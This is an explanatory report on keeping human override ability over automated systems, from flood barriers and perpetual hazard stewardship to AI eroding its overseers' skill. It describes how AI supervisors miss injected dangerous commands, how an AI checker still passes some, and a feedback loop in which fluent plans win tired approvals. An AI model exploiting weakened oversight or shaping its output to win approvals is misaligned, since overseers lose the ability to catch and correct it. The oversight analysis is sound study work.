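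Waasdorp's master's thesis estimates how the probability that the barrier fails to close would change if the crew were better or worse trained. It assumes that this probability is currently 0.01 with a crew of ordinary, or "nominal", training. For typical tasks during a closure, it combines error rates from the nuclear handbook with the chance of a machine failure that makes the task necessary. A simulation draws 10,000 values for each level of training. The thesis then scales all the results so that nominal training gives 0.01.

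The last column below combines the thesis's figures with Mooyaart's simplified storm model. In that model, the sea reaches 3.6 metres about once in 100 years, a level at which Rotterdam's inner flood defences would probably fail if the barrier were open.

| Crew training | Non-closure probability (median) | Expected failures in 100 closures | Average time between floods from failure to close |
|---|---|---|---|
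| Good | 0.004 | 0.4 | 25,000 years |
| Nominal | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 years |
| Poor | 0.09 | 9 | 1,100 years |

With poor training the results also vary much more, and the upper tail reaches 0.35, or 35 failures in 100 closures.

These figures are illustrative. The thesis assumes the 0.01 for nominal training, so only the differences between the rows are results. Nobody has verified the human error rates at the barrier itself. Waasdorp is somewhat reassured that Rijkswaterstaat's own model of human error uses the same handbook, but an error in the handbook could affect both.

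The figure for poor training also looks too high. In the thesis's model, people act only after a machine has failed, so even the worst crew, which would repair nothing, would leave the non-closure probability at the fault tree's value. The thesis gives that value as 0.7 in one chapter and 0.07 in another.

Mooyaart's 4/100 supports 0.07 rather than 0.7. The two analyses are twenty years apart, but 0.04 and 0.07 are of the same order, whereas 0.7 would mean that the machinery failed in most closures. If 0.07 is right, a crew that fixed nothing would have about seven failures in 100 closures, and a poorly trained crew could have nine, or 35, only if it also broke working equipment.

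Maintenance staff can make mistakes. One of Walraven's slides on the difficulty of modelling human error describes a job in which someone overtightened all the bolts. Waasdorp reports that staff serviced a water pump without testing it afterwards and discovered that it was faulty only when they needed it. But the thesis's calculation covers only errors made during a closure, so maintenance errors do not explain the 0.09 figure.

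A safer conclusion is that the failure rate could range from well under one in 100 closures to somewhere between four and seven in 100, depending on the crew's skill. That is still a large range when the legal limit is one in 100.

### Checking the numbers with drills

Storms are too rare to show whether the barrier's non-closure probability is below 1/100. In Mooyaart's storm model, the sea exceeds 3.0 metres about once every 16 years. It would take about 300 closures without a failure to be 95% confident of this (0.99^300 is about 5%), or nearly 5,000 years at that rate. Even a barrier with a 9% chance of failing at each closure would have a 39% chance of completing its first ten without a failure. Rijkswaterstaat also holds test closures, but it cannot create storm conditions for them.

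Testing the crew's repairs is much easier and would take a few years rather than a few millennia. If the fault tree gives a failure probability of 0.07 and the barrier has to reach 0.01, the crew may fail at no more than one repair in seven. Twenty successful drills in a row would show this with 95% confidence. Each kind of repair would need its own series of drills, which would have to include time pressure and unannounced faults.

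The rest of the calculation has problems that drills would not fix. Mooyaart wanted to use the current analysis for his case study but could not reproduce it, because decades of adjustments had left the documentation out of date. He used the 2005 version instead. Waasdorp adds that one person now maintains the fault tree. If that person leaves, Rijkswaterstaat may struggle to explain how it knows that the barrier meets its legal standard.

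### Manual controls in the next version of the software

The barrier's control software is due for replacement, which puts the manual override at risk. Beers and colleagues translated the existing design of BesW, about 15,000 lines of low-level code, into a mathematical model that a computer can check. Their model includes the manual and test modes as well as the automatic one.

They checked 40 statements about how the system should behave, and 36 were true straight away. Most of the others became true after they corrected the model or the wording, but one was wrong. Building the model also exposed a flaw in the original design. When some pumps break down, the software can switch on more of the remaining pumps than the electricity supply allows.

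This is a good way to find mistakes that would otherwise appear only during an emergency, and it gives the builders of the next system a precise description of what the manual controls must do. To keep the model manageable, Beers and colleagues left out the messages the system sends to its operators and ruled out some orders the real design accepts, such as moving a gate out before its dock door is open. The model can therefore show that a manual command has the right effect, but not that the crew would know when to give it or that the system would cope with a badly timed one.

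### People first and the computer second

The Eastern Scheldt barrier, further south, has the opposite arrangement. A team of people reads the forecasts and decides whether to close it. If the gates are still open when the measured water level reaches 3 metres above datum, an emergency system closes them automatically.

This gives people regular practice at the decision, since the barrier has closed roughly once a year. The automatic system can also be very simple, because it responds to the water already there and does not need a forecast.

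The team and the fallback can each be much less reliable than BOS. Suppose the team misses a necessary closure once in 1,000 times, as CGI's figure implies, and the fallback fails once in 100 times (an invented figure). If the two fail independently, both will fail together once in 100,000 times, which is the failure rate the designers of the Maeslant barrier required of BOS alone. This calculation covers only the decision to close, and both arrangements still need working gates and power.

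This fallback would be hard to use at the Maeslant barrier. Closing takes two and a half hours, so waiting until the water had reached 3 metres would probably be too late. A trigger at 2 metres would leave more time, but the sea reaches that level in a typical year, and each unnecessary closure would shut one of the world's busiest ports. The computer in Rotterdam therefore has to act on a forecast, so the people who back it up need to understand forecasts too.

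Rijkswaterstaat could still let people at the Maeslant barrier practise deciding when to close it. During each threatening storm, the team could write down whether and when it would close the barrier before seeing BOS's decision. This would take almost no extra work, and any disagreement would be worth investigating, whether the team or BOS turned out to be right.

### A spacecraft that nobody could command

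The crew in Rotterdam at least has working controls, whereas NASA lost its controls for the ISEE-3 spacecraft. NASA launched the craft in 1978 to study the solar wind, later sent it past a comet, and ended the mission in 1997. In 1999 it scrapped the ground transmitters that could send the craft commands. The spacecraft's own radio still worked, and its orbit was due to bring it back near the Earth in 2014.

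NASA decided that replacing the transmitters was not worth the money. Volunteers raised about $160,000 from the public, tracked down old documents, and reproduced the missing equipment largely in software. With NASA's permission, they installed a new transmitter at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. In May 2014 they commanded the spacecraft, and in July they briefly fired its thrusters.

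They then tried a longer firing to change its course, but it failed, probably because the nitrogen that pushed fuel to the thrusters had leaked away. Contact ended that September.

The volunteers had recovered the records, the skill and the means to send a command, but nobody had been able to maintain the spacecraft. They discovered the fault only when they needed the thrusters. The same could happen with a manual valve if staff test only the control-room button and never check that the valve moves.

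### A return to manual work after a cyberattack

In March 2019, criminals attacked Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The company refused to pay. It cut its plants off from the network and told staff to run what they could by hand, with paper orders and instructions. At some plants, retired workers came back to help because they remembered how to do the job without the computers.

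The smelters kept production close to normal with more manual work. The division that shapes aluminium into parts for customers depended more on its computers, and was still running at about half capacity several days after the attack. Recovery took months, and the attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

Norsk Hydro was lucky that the people who had done the work by hand had retired recently enough to come back and show others how. If the same attack came thirty years later, the plants would have to rely on whatever their current staff had practised.

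## Institutions and funds that keep care going for centuries

Training, archives and practice sessions all need an organisation with the money and authority to order them. Few organisations last for centuries, so engineers who deal with very long-lived hazards first ask whether they can do without one.

### Sealing a hazard or looking after it

The owners of a hazard can seal it away and rely on passive safety, as with a nuclear waste repository deep in stable rock. Or they can choose continuing stewardship, in which each generation looks after the hazard and trains and equips the next. The case for sealing is that nuclear waste stays dangerous for far longer than any government has lasted, and that people who never used the electricity don't have to look after a repository that works.

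Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* (2006), the operators of certain repositories should maintain "active institutional controls", such as guards, for as long as practicable. But when they calculate whether the waste will stay isolated for 10,000 years, as they must, they may not count on those controls for more than 100 years after disposal. The design has to work without the controls after that, even if they are still in place.

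The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico must follow this rule. Mraz reports that it must have fences, gates and armed patrols for the first 100 years after closure. Operators can claim credit for markers and records for longer, up to a limit of several hundred years according to J. J. Keller's *Passive institutional controls*, a copy of the regulation. They may never assume that these measures rule out intrusion entirely. The Environmental Protection Agency wrote in the Federal Register in 1985 that it did not think institutions could completely prevent accidental drilling into a repository.

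*Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, was just as doubtful about contaminated land. The Department of Energy expected that 109 of its 144 waste sites would never be clean enough for unrestricted use, and planned to protect people with barriers, land-use restrictions and monitoring. One of the report's findings is headed "Institutional Controls Will Fail", though beneath that heading the committee wrote only that failures were likely, possibly in the near term. The committee advised planners to assume that many barriers and stewardship measures would eventually fail. It thought stewardship might be an alternative to clean-up for up to a few hundred years, but perhaps not for thousands.

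The committee also noticed that analysts judge institutions more leniently than they judge engineering. A repository's safety assessment has to consider any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. Nobody had a method for examining an organisation that thoroughly. An institution can therefore look safer than a concrete barrier just because analysts have considered fewer ways for it to fail.

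### The case for rolling stewardship

Gordon Edwards (2024), in *Rolling Stewardship of Nuclear Waste*, argues for keeping the waste where people can watch it. In his view, nobody has shown that burial works, and nobody would detect a leak in a sealed chamber until it was too late. By then people might have forgotten what the waste was or how to contain it. He wants each generation to monitor, repair and eventually replace thick-walled containers kept away from large bodies of water, and to pass on the knowledge and resources to the next. Each generation would then have to explain the waste only to its successors, rather than to strangers 10,000 years away.

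Edwards cites three underground repositories as failures, two in Germany and the one in New Mexico, although the New Mexico site reopened after its 2014 accident.

Critics reply that the chain of handovers must never break. Suppose a handover happens every 30 years and each has a 98% chance of success, the same invented figure as for Sebeok's relay of signs. The chain then has about an 82% chance of lasting 300 years without a break, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting 10,000. A broken chain can sometimes be restored, as it was at Ise, but a leaking container may need repair before a century-long gap ends.

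The two sides therefore disagree less about the next few centuries than about what comes after. The American rule already combines their approaches to some extent, since people can look after the waste while they are able to, and the rock still contains it if they stop. Operators must monitor a repository after disposal until no significant concerns remain, and most of the waste must be retrievable for a reasonable period.

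Since an override always needs people, its closer precedents are hazards that nobody can leave alone.

### Pumping the Ruhr dry

Germany stopped mining hard coal in 2018, but it must keep pumping water in its former mining areas. As RAG-Stiftung's *Perpetual obligations* explains, rain and surface water seep into the old workings, hundreds of metres down, and pick up salts and iron. Without pumps, this water would rise until it reached drinking water supplies. Mining also made whole districts sink, in extreme cases by 25 metres, and they would flood if nobody drained them. More than a billion cubic metres of water have to be moved each year, according to RAG-Stiftung's *Ruhr region*.

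RAG-Stiftung is a private foundation set up in 2007 to pay, from 2019 onwards, for managing mine water, draining sunken land and cleaning groundwater. Its subsidiary, the former mining company RAG, manages the mine water, and regional water associations more than a century old drain the land. RAG-Stiftung reports that in 2022, 63% of the money went to mine water, 34% to drainage and 3% to groundwater cleaning.

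RAG is also trying to reduce the care the mines need. It plans to let the mine water rise, while keeping it well below the drinking water, so that the pumps use less energy. *Mine Water in the Ruhr Area* describes the 2019 plan to cut the pumping stations in the Ruhr from ten to six. Some of the permits have been slow to arrive.

The foundation's trustees include the premiers of North Rhine-Westphalia and Saarland, two federal ministers and the head of the mining union. If the money runs out, the two states have to cover the shortfall, with the federal government paying a third. Because these governments have members on the board, they can see a shortfall coming before they have to pay for it.

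The foundation supports a research centre at a university in Bochum that studies the after-effects of mining, to preserve the necessary expertise. The foundation has an easier task than the owners of a closed repository, because people who run pumps every day are unlikely to forget why the pumps are needed.

### How large a fund has to be

A fund can pay a cost forever if it spends no more each year than it earns after inflation. A fund of size F with a real return of r earns rF a year, so a yearly cost of C needs a fund of C/r. The table shows the fund needed for a cost of €100 million a year, and what would happen to a €5 billion fund whose founders had assumed a 2% return.

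| Real return | Fund needed | What happens to a fund of €5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €10 billion | Runs out after about 70 years |
| 1.5% | €6.7 billion | Runs out after about 93 years |
| 2% | €5 billion | Keeps its value |
| 3% | €3.3 billion | Doubles in about 47 years |

A difference of half a percentage point determines whether the fund lasts forever or runs out in less than a century. The mistake is hard to spot because, at a return of 1%, the fund would lose only about a tenth of its value in the first ten years, which could easily pass for a bad decade on the stock market.

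Rising costs require a larger fund, just as low returns do. If the annual cost C grows g faster than inflation each year, and the fund earns a return of r after inflation, the fund must hold C/(r − g). With a 2% return and 1% growth in costs, spending €100 million a year requires €10 billion. If costs grow at the same rate as the fund's return, no fund is large enough.

The Ruhr foundation spent €309 million on its perpetual tasks in 2025, 7% more than the year before, and ended the year with assets of €15.9 billion, according to RAG-Stiftung's *EUR 2 billion for perpetual obligations* (2026). To pay that much forever, it needs a real return of about 1.9% on those assets. RAG-Stiftung's *Annual Financial Statements 2025* uses a more cautious 1.42% for the distant future, at which the same assets would support only about €226 million a year. The statements value the whole obligation at €31.4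 billion, of which the foundation has set aside €9.87 billion in its accounts.

The foundation expects to close the gap by earning more than the cautious rate, and so far it has paid every bill out of income. Its income in 2025 was €634 million, more than twice what it spent on the perpetual tasks. But with 2% inflation, its €15.9 billion of assets must grow by about €318 million a year to keep their value. If all of that growth had to come from income, €316 million would have been left in 2025, barely enough for the year's costs. Rising share and property prices could provide some of the growth instead. But nearly a third of the 2025 income came from a private equity fund that is selling off its investments, so that income will not continue indefinitely.

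The foundation also owns about 46% of one chemical company, Evonik, and this stake loses €213.5 million in value for every euro that Evonik's share price falls. The foundation is gradually selling the stake because few companies last as long as the pumps will have to run.

A large fund can also tempt a government that is short of money. If a government had a 1% chance of taking the fund each year (an invented figure), the fund would have a 37% chance of surviving a century, however well its managers invested.

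### Arsenic in frozen ground

Giant Mine, a former gold mine beside a large lake at Yellowknife in northern Canada, has 237,000 tonnes of highly poisonous, water-soluble arsenic trioxide dust in underground chambers. Its last owner went bankrupt in 1999, leaving the federal government to pay for the clean-up. *A giant environmental legacy*, an undated Canadian Mining Journal article, put the cost at C$600 million and predicted that it would rise. *Canada advances plan to freeze Giant mine's toxic waste* later put it at C$4.4 billion. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same work, but a fund based on the first would have been far too small.

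The government is freezing the ground around the chambers to keep water out. It uses thermosyphons, sealed tubes of pressurised carbon dioxide that carry heat from the ground up to the cold air. They need no outside power and keep the ground at −5°C or below. Natalie Plato, the official in charge, told Business Elite Canada that the dust would stay frozen indefinitely.

The site still depends on staff to check the temperatures, step in if the ground starts to thaw, and treat contaminated water from the mine. The climate is warming, and the current plan is to keep the dust frozen for at least 100 years. The site would probably survive a few years of neglect better than the Ruhr would, because the tubes keep working unattended, but it could not survive being abandoned.

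A 2015 agreement created an independent board to oversee the project. The Giant Mine Oversight Board's *Research Program Overview & Next Steps* (2025) explains that the board also manages research into a permanent solution. The project pays for that research, but its team does not always agree with the board's conclusions. Cabin Radio's *Oversight board continues to push for permanent arsenic solution* reports that the board thinks workers could safely extract the dust. The board has also publicly objected to a plan to put more contaminated waste underground. In Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *What's happening at Giant Mine?* (2025), the project team replies that freezing is still the best method and points out that the board's own 2017 study reached the same conclusion.

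Officials are writing a Perpetual Care Plan for future caretakers of the Giant Mine site. According to the Government of the Northwest Territories' *Giant Mine Remediation Project*, the plan will include emergency procedures and ways of explaining the danger as language and culture change, and it will cover records, the transfer of knowledge, and funding. The project held its first public meeting on the plan in June 2026, and Plato expects a first draft in 2027.

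Canada is working out how to fund permanent care more than 25 years after the owner's bankruptcy. Germany set up its foundation 11 years before the last mine closed, while a profitable company still existed and its shares could pay for it.

### Dutch water boards and a court in Valencia

Both of these arrangements are young, so they cannot show what lasts for centuries. Some organisations that manage water are much older.

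The Dutch water board of Rijnland, around Leiden, has existed since at least 1255. Water boards maintain dikes, drain land and treat sewage. Residents elect most of their governing members, and the boards raise their own taxes, so dike repairs do not have to compete with hospitals for money from the national budget. In the Middle Ages, a farmer who could not maintain his section of a dike might have to plant his spade in it and leave. Whoever pulled the spade out took over the farm and the duty to maintain that section.

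In Valencia, in eastern Spain, a court of farmers meets outside the cathedral every Thursday at noon to settle disputes over irrigation water. The users of eight canals elect the judges. Hearings are oral and quick, and the judges who decide a case come from the opposite side of the river to the accused farmer's canal. Tradition dates the court to about 960, though the written evidence is later.

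The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used Valencia as one of her main examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how communities manage shared water, pasture, forests and fisheries. She noted that 84 irrigators from two of the canals met in 1435 to agree on formal rules. Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. Three of them help explain how people keep up a duty for centuries.

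First, the people who do the work bear the consequences, since farmers who neglect a canal lose their own crops to drought. Second, monitoring one another takes almost no effort, because the farmer whose turn is next is already waiting at the gate and will notice if a neighbour takes too much. Third, the users can change the rules when conditions change, without waiting for a distant government to notice the problem.

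Nuclear waste lacks most of these advantages, because a leak may harm people who live much later or somewhere else. Finland gave the municipality of Eurajoki a binding veto over the repository there, and nuclear facilities came to provide about a third of its tax revenue, according to Ialenti's *What America Owes The Nuclear Future*. The veto and the revenue gave residents a say and a reason to accept the repository, but their descendants will have less reason to keep watching it once it has closed and the revenue has gone.

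An override can have a similar weakness if the people who pay for its upkeep would not suffer from its failure.

Even people who live with the consequences may prepare only for the dangers they see often. In 1950 the Netherlands had roughly 2,500 water boards, down from about 3,500 a century earlier, and many were small and short of money and expertise. A farmer soon notices a blocked ditch, but a dike that is half a metre too low looks fine until an exceptional storm. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands and showed that many dikes were too low or in poor condition. Many boards merged afterwards, and there are now 21. The larger boards can employ specialists, though their members are further from any particular dike.

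### The organisations that did not last

Rijnland and Valencia are famous because they survived, but a few organisations would last for centuries by luck alone. If 3,500 organisations each had a 1% chance of closing every year, about three would remain after 700 years (3,500 × 0.99^700). Anyone who studied only those three might attribute their survival to their elections or Thursday meetings, even if the thousands that closed had held them too.

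Ostrom reduced this problem by also studying arrangements that had failed or were fragile, including fisheries in Turkey and irrigation in Sri Lanka. Her successful cases had most of the eight features, and the failures had few. This is better evidence than a list of survivors, but she still chose from cases that other researchers had happened to study.

If survival means that somebody still maintains the dikes, most of the vanished water boards did not fail, because they merged with other boards. Some real failures left no organisation to study. In 1421, after years of political conflict and poor dike maintenance, a storm flooded the Grote Waard, a large area of farmland near Dordrecht. Much of the land was never recovered, and part of it is now a wetland.

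### When the office outlives its authority

An organisation can keep its name and legal powers after it has lost the ability to use those powers. The US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board exists to check the Department of Energy's work on nuclear waste. Ialenti reports that the government removed all but one of the board's members in 2025.

The US Department of Energy has a legal duty that it cannot carry out. From 1982, nuclear power companies paid a fee on the electricity they generated, and in return the department had to start taking their spent fuel by the end of January 1998, but it never did. Congress had restricted it to a single site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the government withdrew the project's funding in 2009. Courts have since awarded the companies more than $12 billion of taxpayers' money.

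The law also forbids the department to build a central temporary store until a permanent repository has a licence. Ialenti, who managed a $24 million programme to discuss such stores with the public, points out that building them would have been illegal. The work had money, staff and a mandate, but the department lacked the legal authority to complete it.

Authority can also fade without any political dispute. The National Research Council calls one cause the "atrophy of vigilance". A long run without accidents makes people complacent, and managers looking for savings cut the work that seems to produce nothing. More than 8,000 tankers had used the Alaskan port of Valdez without a catastrophe before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. That night a third mate was in control of the ship, and the coastguards on duty were not watching the radar that earlier cuts had left them.

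Observers cannot always tell whether an institution's authority has faded. On many Thursdays the court in Valencia has no cases and finishes within minutes, in front of a crowd of tourists. Farmers may obey the rules because they know the court is there. They may also have less to argue about, because the city has built over much of the farmland and reservoirs upstream have made the water supply steadier.

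### Inspections that the law requires

Lawmakers can slow this decline by requiring inspections on a fixed schedule, so that checks don't depend on someone being worried. Dutch law requires the managers of the main flood defences to assess them against a legal standard at least every 12 years. In 2011, under an earlier schedule, about a third of the defences fell short, and the public learned of this without a flood. The national government and the water boards now share the cost of strengthening the defences.

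An inspection achieves little unless someone has to act on its findings in time. British law requires an independent engineer to inspect large reservoirs at least every ten years. An engineer inspected the Toddbrook dam in Derbyshire in November 2018 and recommended work on its spillway. In August 2019, before the owner had finished the work, part of the spillway collapsed, and about 1,500 people had to leave their homes.

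The inspections can also become a formality. American law requires reviews of many contaminated sites every five years, but the National Research Council doubted, based on past reviews, that future ones would be thorough or even take place when needed. It recommended giving more than one organisation responsibility for the same task.

A second organisation could make permanent loss of the authority to override much less likely. In the illustration at the start of the report, authority had a 2% chance of lapsing each decade and never came back, which gives an 18% chance of losing it within a century. Suppose instead that two organisations each have that 2% chance, independently, and either can restore the other at the end of each decade. Authority is then lost for good only if both lapse in the same decade. The chance of that is 0.04% per decade, or about 0.4% over a century.

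This works only if the two organisations are independent. If the same legislature pays for both, one budget vote can close both. The National Research Council warned that Congress can always repeal a commitment or stop funding it. A water board with its own taxes, or a foundation with its own investments, is harder to shut down this way. It also helps to require inspectors to publish their findings by a fixed date, because people outside the government can then notice if a report is missing.

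## How using AI weakens the people who oversee it

An organisation with secure funding and full legal authority can still lose the ability to override an automated system if its staff can no longer tell when the system is going wrong. Supervising an AI system every day may itself make staff worse at supervising it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in 1983, when automation ran industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then gets the rare, difficult cases without the routine work that used to prepare people for them. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it now applies to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own.

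Operators can become less capable in three ways. Experienced people lose skills they stop using. Newcomers never learn those skills, because the machine does the work they would have practiced on, as happened to trainees in robotic surgery. Even a skilled person's attention wanders after hours of watching a machine that is nearly always right.

People who oversee AI may stop paying attention, lose their skill, or never learn it, and each problem needs a different remedy. Lapsed attention may recover after a break, and people can retrain in a skill they have lost. A newcomer who never learned needs a teacher, and if a profession trains no newcomers for forty years, it may have no teachers left. Researchers often cannot tell from studies of AI users which of these problems they are seeing. For example, a doctor who misses something may have lost the ability to recognise it or may not have been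 looking.

### Finding growths with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so their doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

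This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways the study did not record. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also saw the largest falls, as would be expected if their earlier results were partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

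In the study's AI-assisted colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. Perhaps the tool made up for only part of the skill that doctors had lost by using it, or perhaps the patients and the workload had changed in a way that lowered the rate with or without AI.

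If AI did cause the fall, the doctors seem more likely to have lost attention than skill, because three months is a short time for people with decades of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the tool. The team also cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less while AI helped them.

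A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, done before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

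| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling may wear off after people stop using the tool. That would help a hospital that decides to give up AI, but it would help less in an override, because people who have to take over from a failed system will usually have been relying on it until that moment, like the Polish doctors.

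The Norwegian trial does not rule out deskilling either. Its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. The trial excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the first that an inattentive doctor misses. The inexperienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

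A Japanese study was also reassuring. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises its results for 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving at unaided work, and the others showed no significant change. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. People tend to improve over three years anyway, so the doctors in the study might have improved faster without it.

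*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. In a reply to their critics, they wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, though they noted that heavy automation has also weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

Some of those critics doubt that the decline would be bad even if it is real. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on a tool to spot growths may put more effort into other tasks, such as examining the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They concede that this becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Overrides depend on those abilities, so the objection is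 weaker for overrides than for ordinary medical care.

### Programmers who never learned the tool

The experienced doctors in these studies had learned their job long before the AI arrived. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

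The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which a person checking an AI's work has to do. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to fix their own mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. The AI group was only slightly faster on average, and the difference could easily have been chance.

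Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
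| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two people in the last row spent four and a half minutes longer than those in the first and scored more than twice as well. But two is a small sample, and because everyone chose their own approach, asking questions may have helped them learn or they may have asked more questions because they were already keen to learn.

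The experiment took about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work. It also cannot show what happens to someone who learns the entire trade with AI, since nearly all the participants had been programming for at least four years. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because agents leave the user with less to do, but they have not tested this.

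Other experiments have produced broadly similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that they repeatedly find AI can improve people's work while they are using it but leave their later unaided performance unchanged or worse. Much depends on how people use the tool. The paper stresses that this does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Existing data mostly show how people use the skills they already have, and little about whether the next generation is acquiring them. An employer can easily see how much code its junior staff produce with AI, but would have to test them without it to find out what they have learned.

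At least one study of beginners suggests the opposite. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result. It is plausible, though, that beginners learn where to look from an AI that points at growths, but miss the part worth learning when an AI writes a finished program for them.

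### What people approve when an agent keeps asking

Lapses of attention are easier to study than lost skill because software can log every approval. Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software for its user. Its original default settings required the user's approval before each action.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users were moving from approving every action to letting the agent run and stepping in when necessary.

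Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. Some of their trust may well be justified. When Anthropic's staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

There are also less favourable explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who dislike the agent probably give up long before their 750th session. Users interrupted to supply missing information or corrections in about a third of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Most importantly, the figures do not measure how many mistakes users missed.

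Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

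Lack of skill is unlikely to be the main reason testers missed commands, since the commands were obviously dangerous and the catch rate fell within a single session. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through more than 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of tiredness. Real users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so people still seem to scrutinise proposals that are substantial and infrequent.

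Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. In August 2026 it began replacing most requests for permission with "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action. That system blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

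Auto mode probably makes most sessions safer, but it puts its users in the position Bainbridge described. If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge an unusually troublesome session with little or no recent practice at reviewing commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

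### Tired approvals as training data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in August 2026 that "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent reliably, a person needs to know the subject, keep track of what the agent is doing, and be willing to question it. Using the agent gives people fewer chances to practise any of this. Users also want the task finished, which conflicts with their responsibility to delay it if something looks wrong.

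A bored operator in an automated factory did not change how the machine behaved. With AI, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn, careless supervision could shape the next version of the system through a feedback loop:

1. A tired user approves a plan because it is fluent and sounds reasonable.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training.
3. The next version produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim.
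4. Users find less to question, so they check less and approve more.

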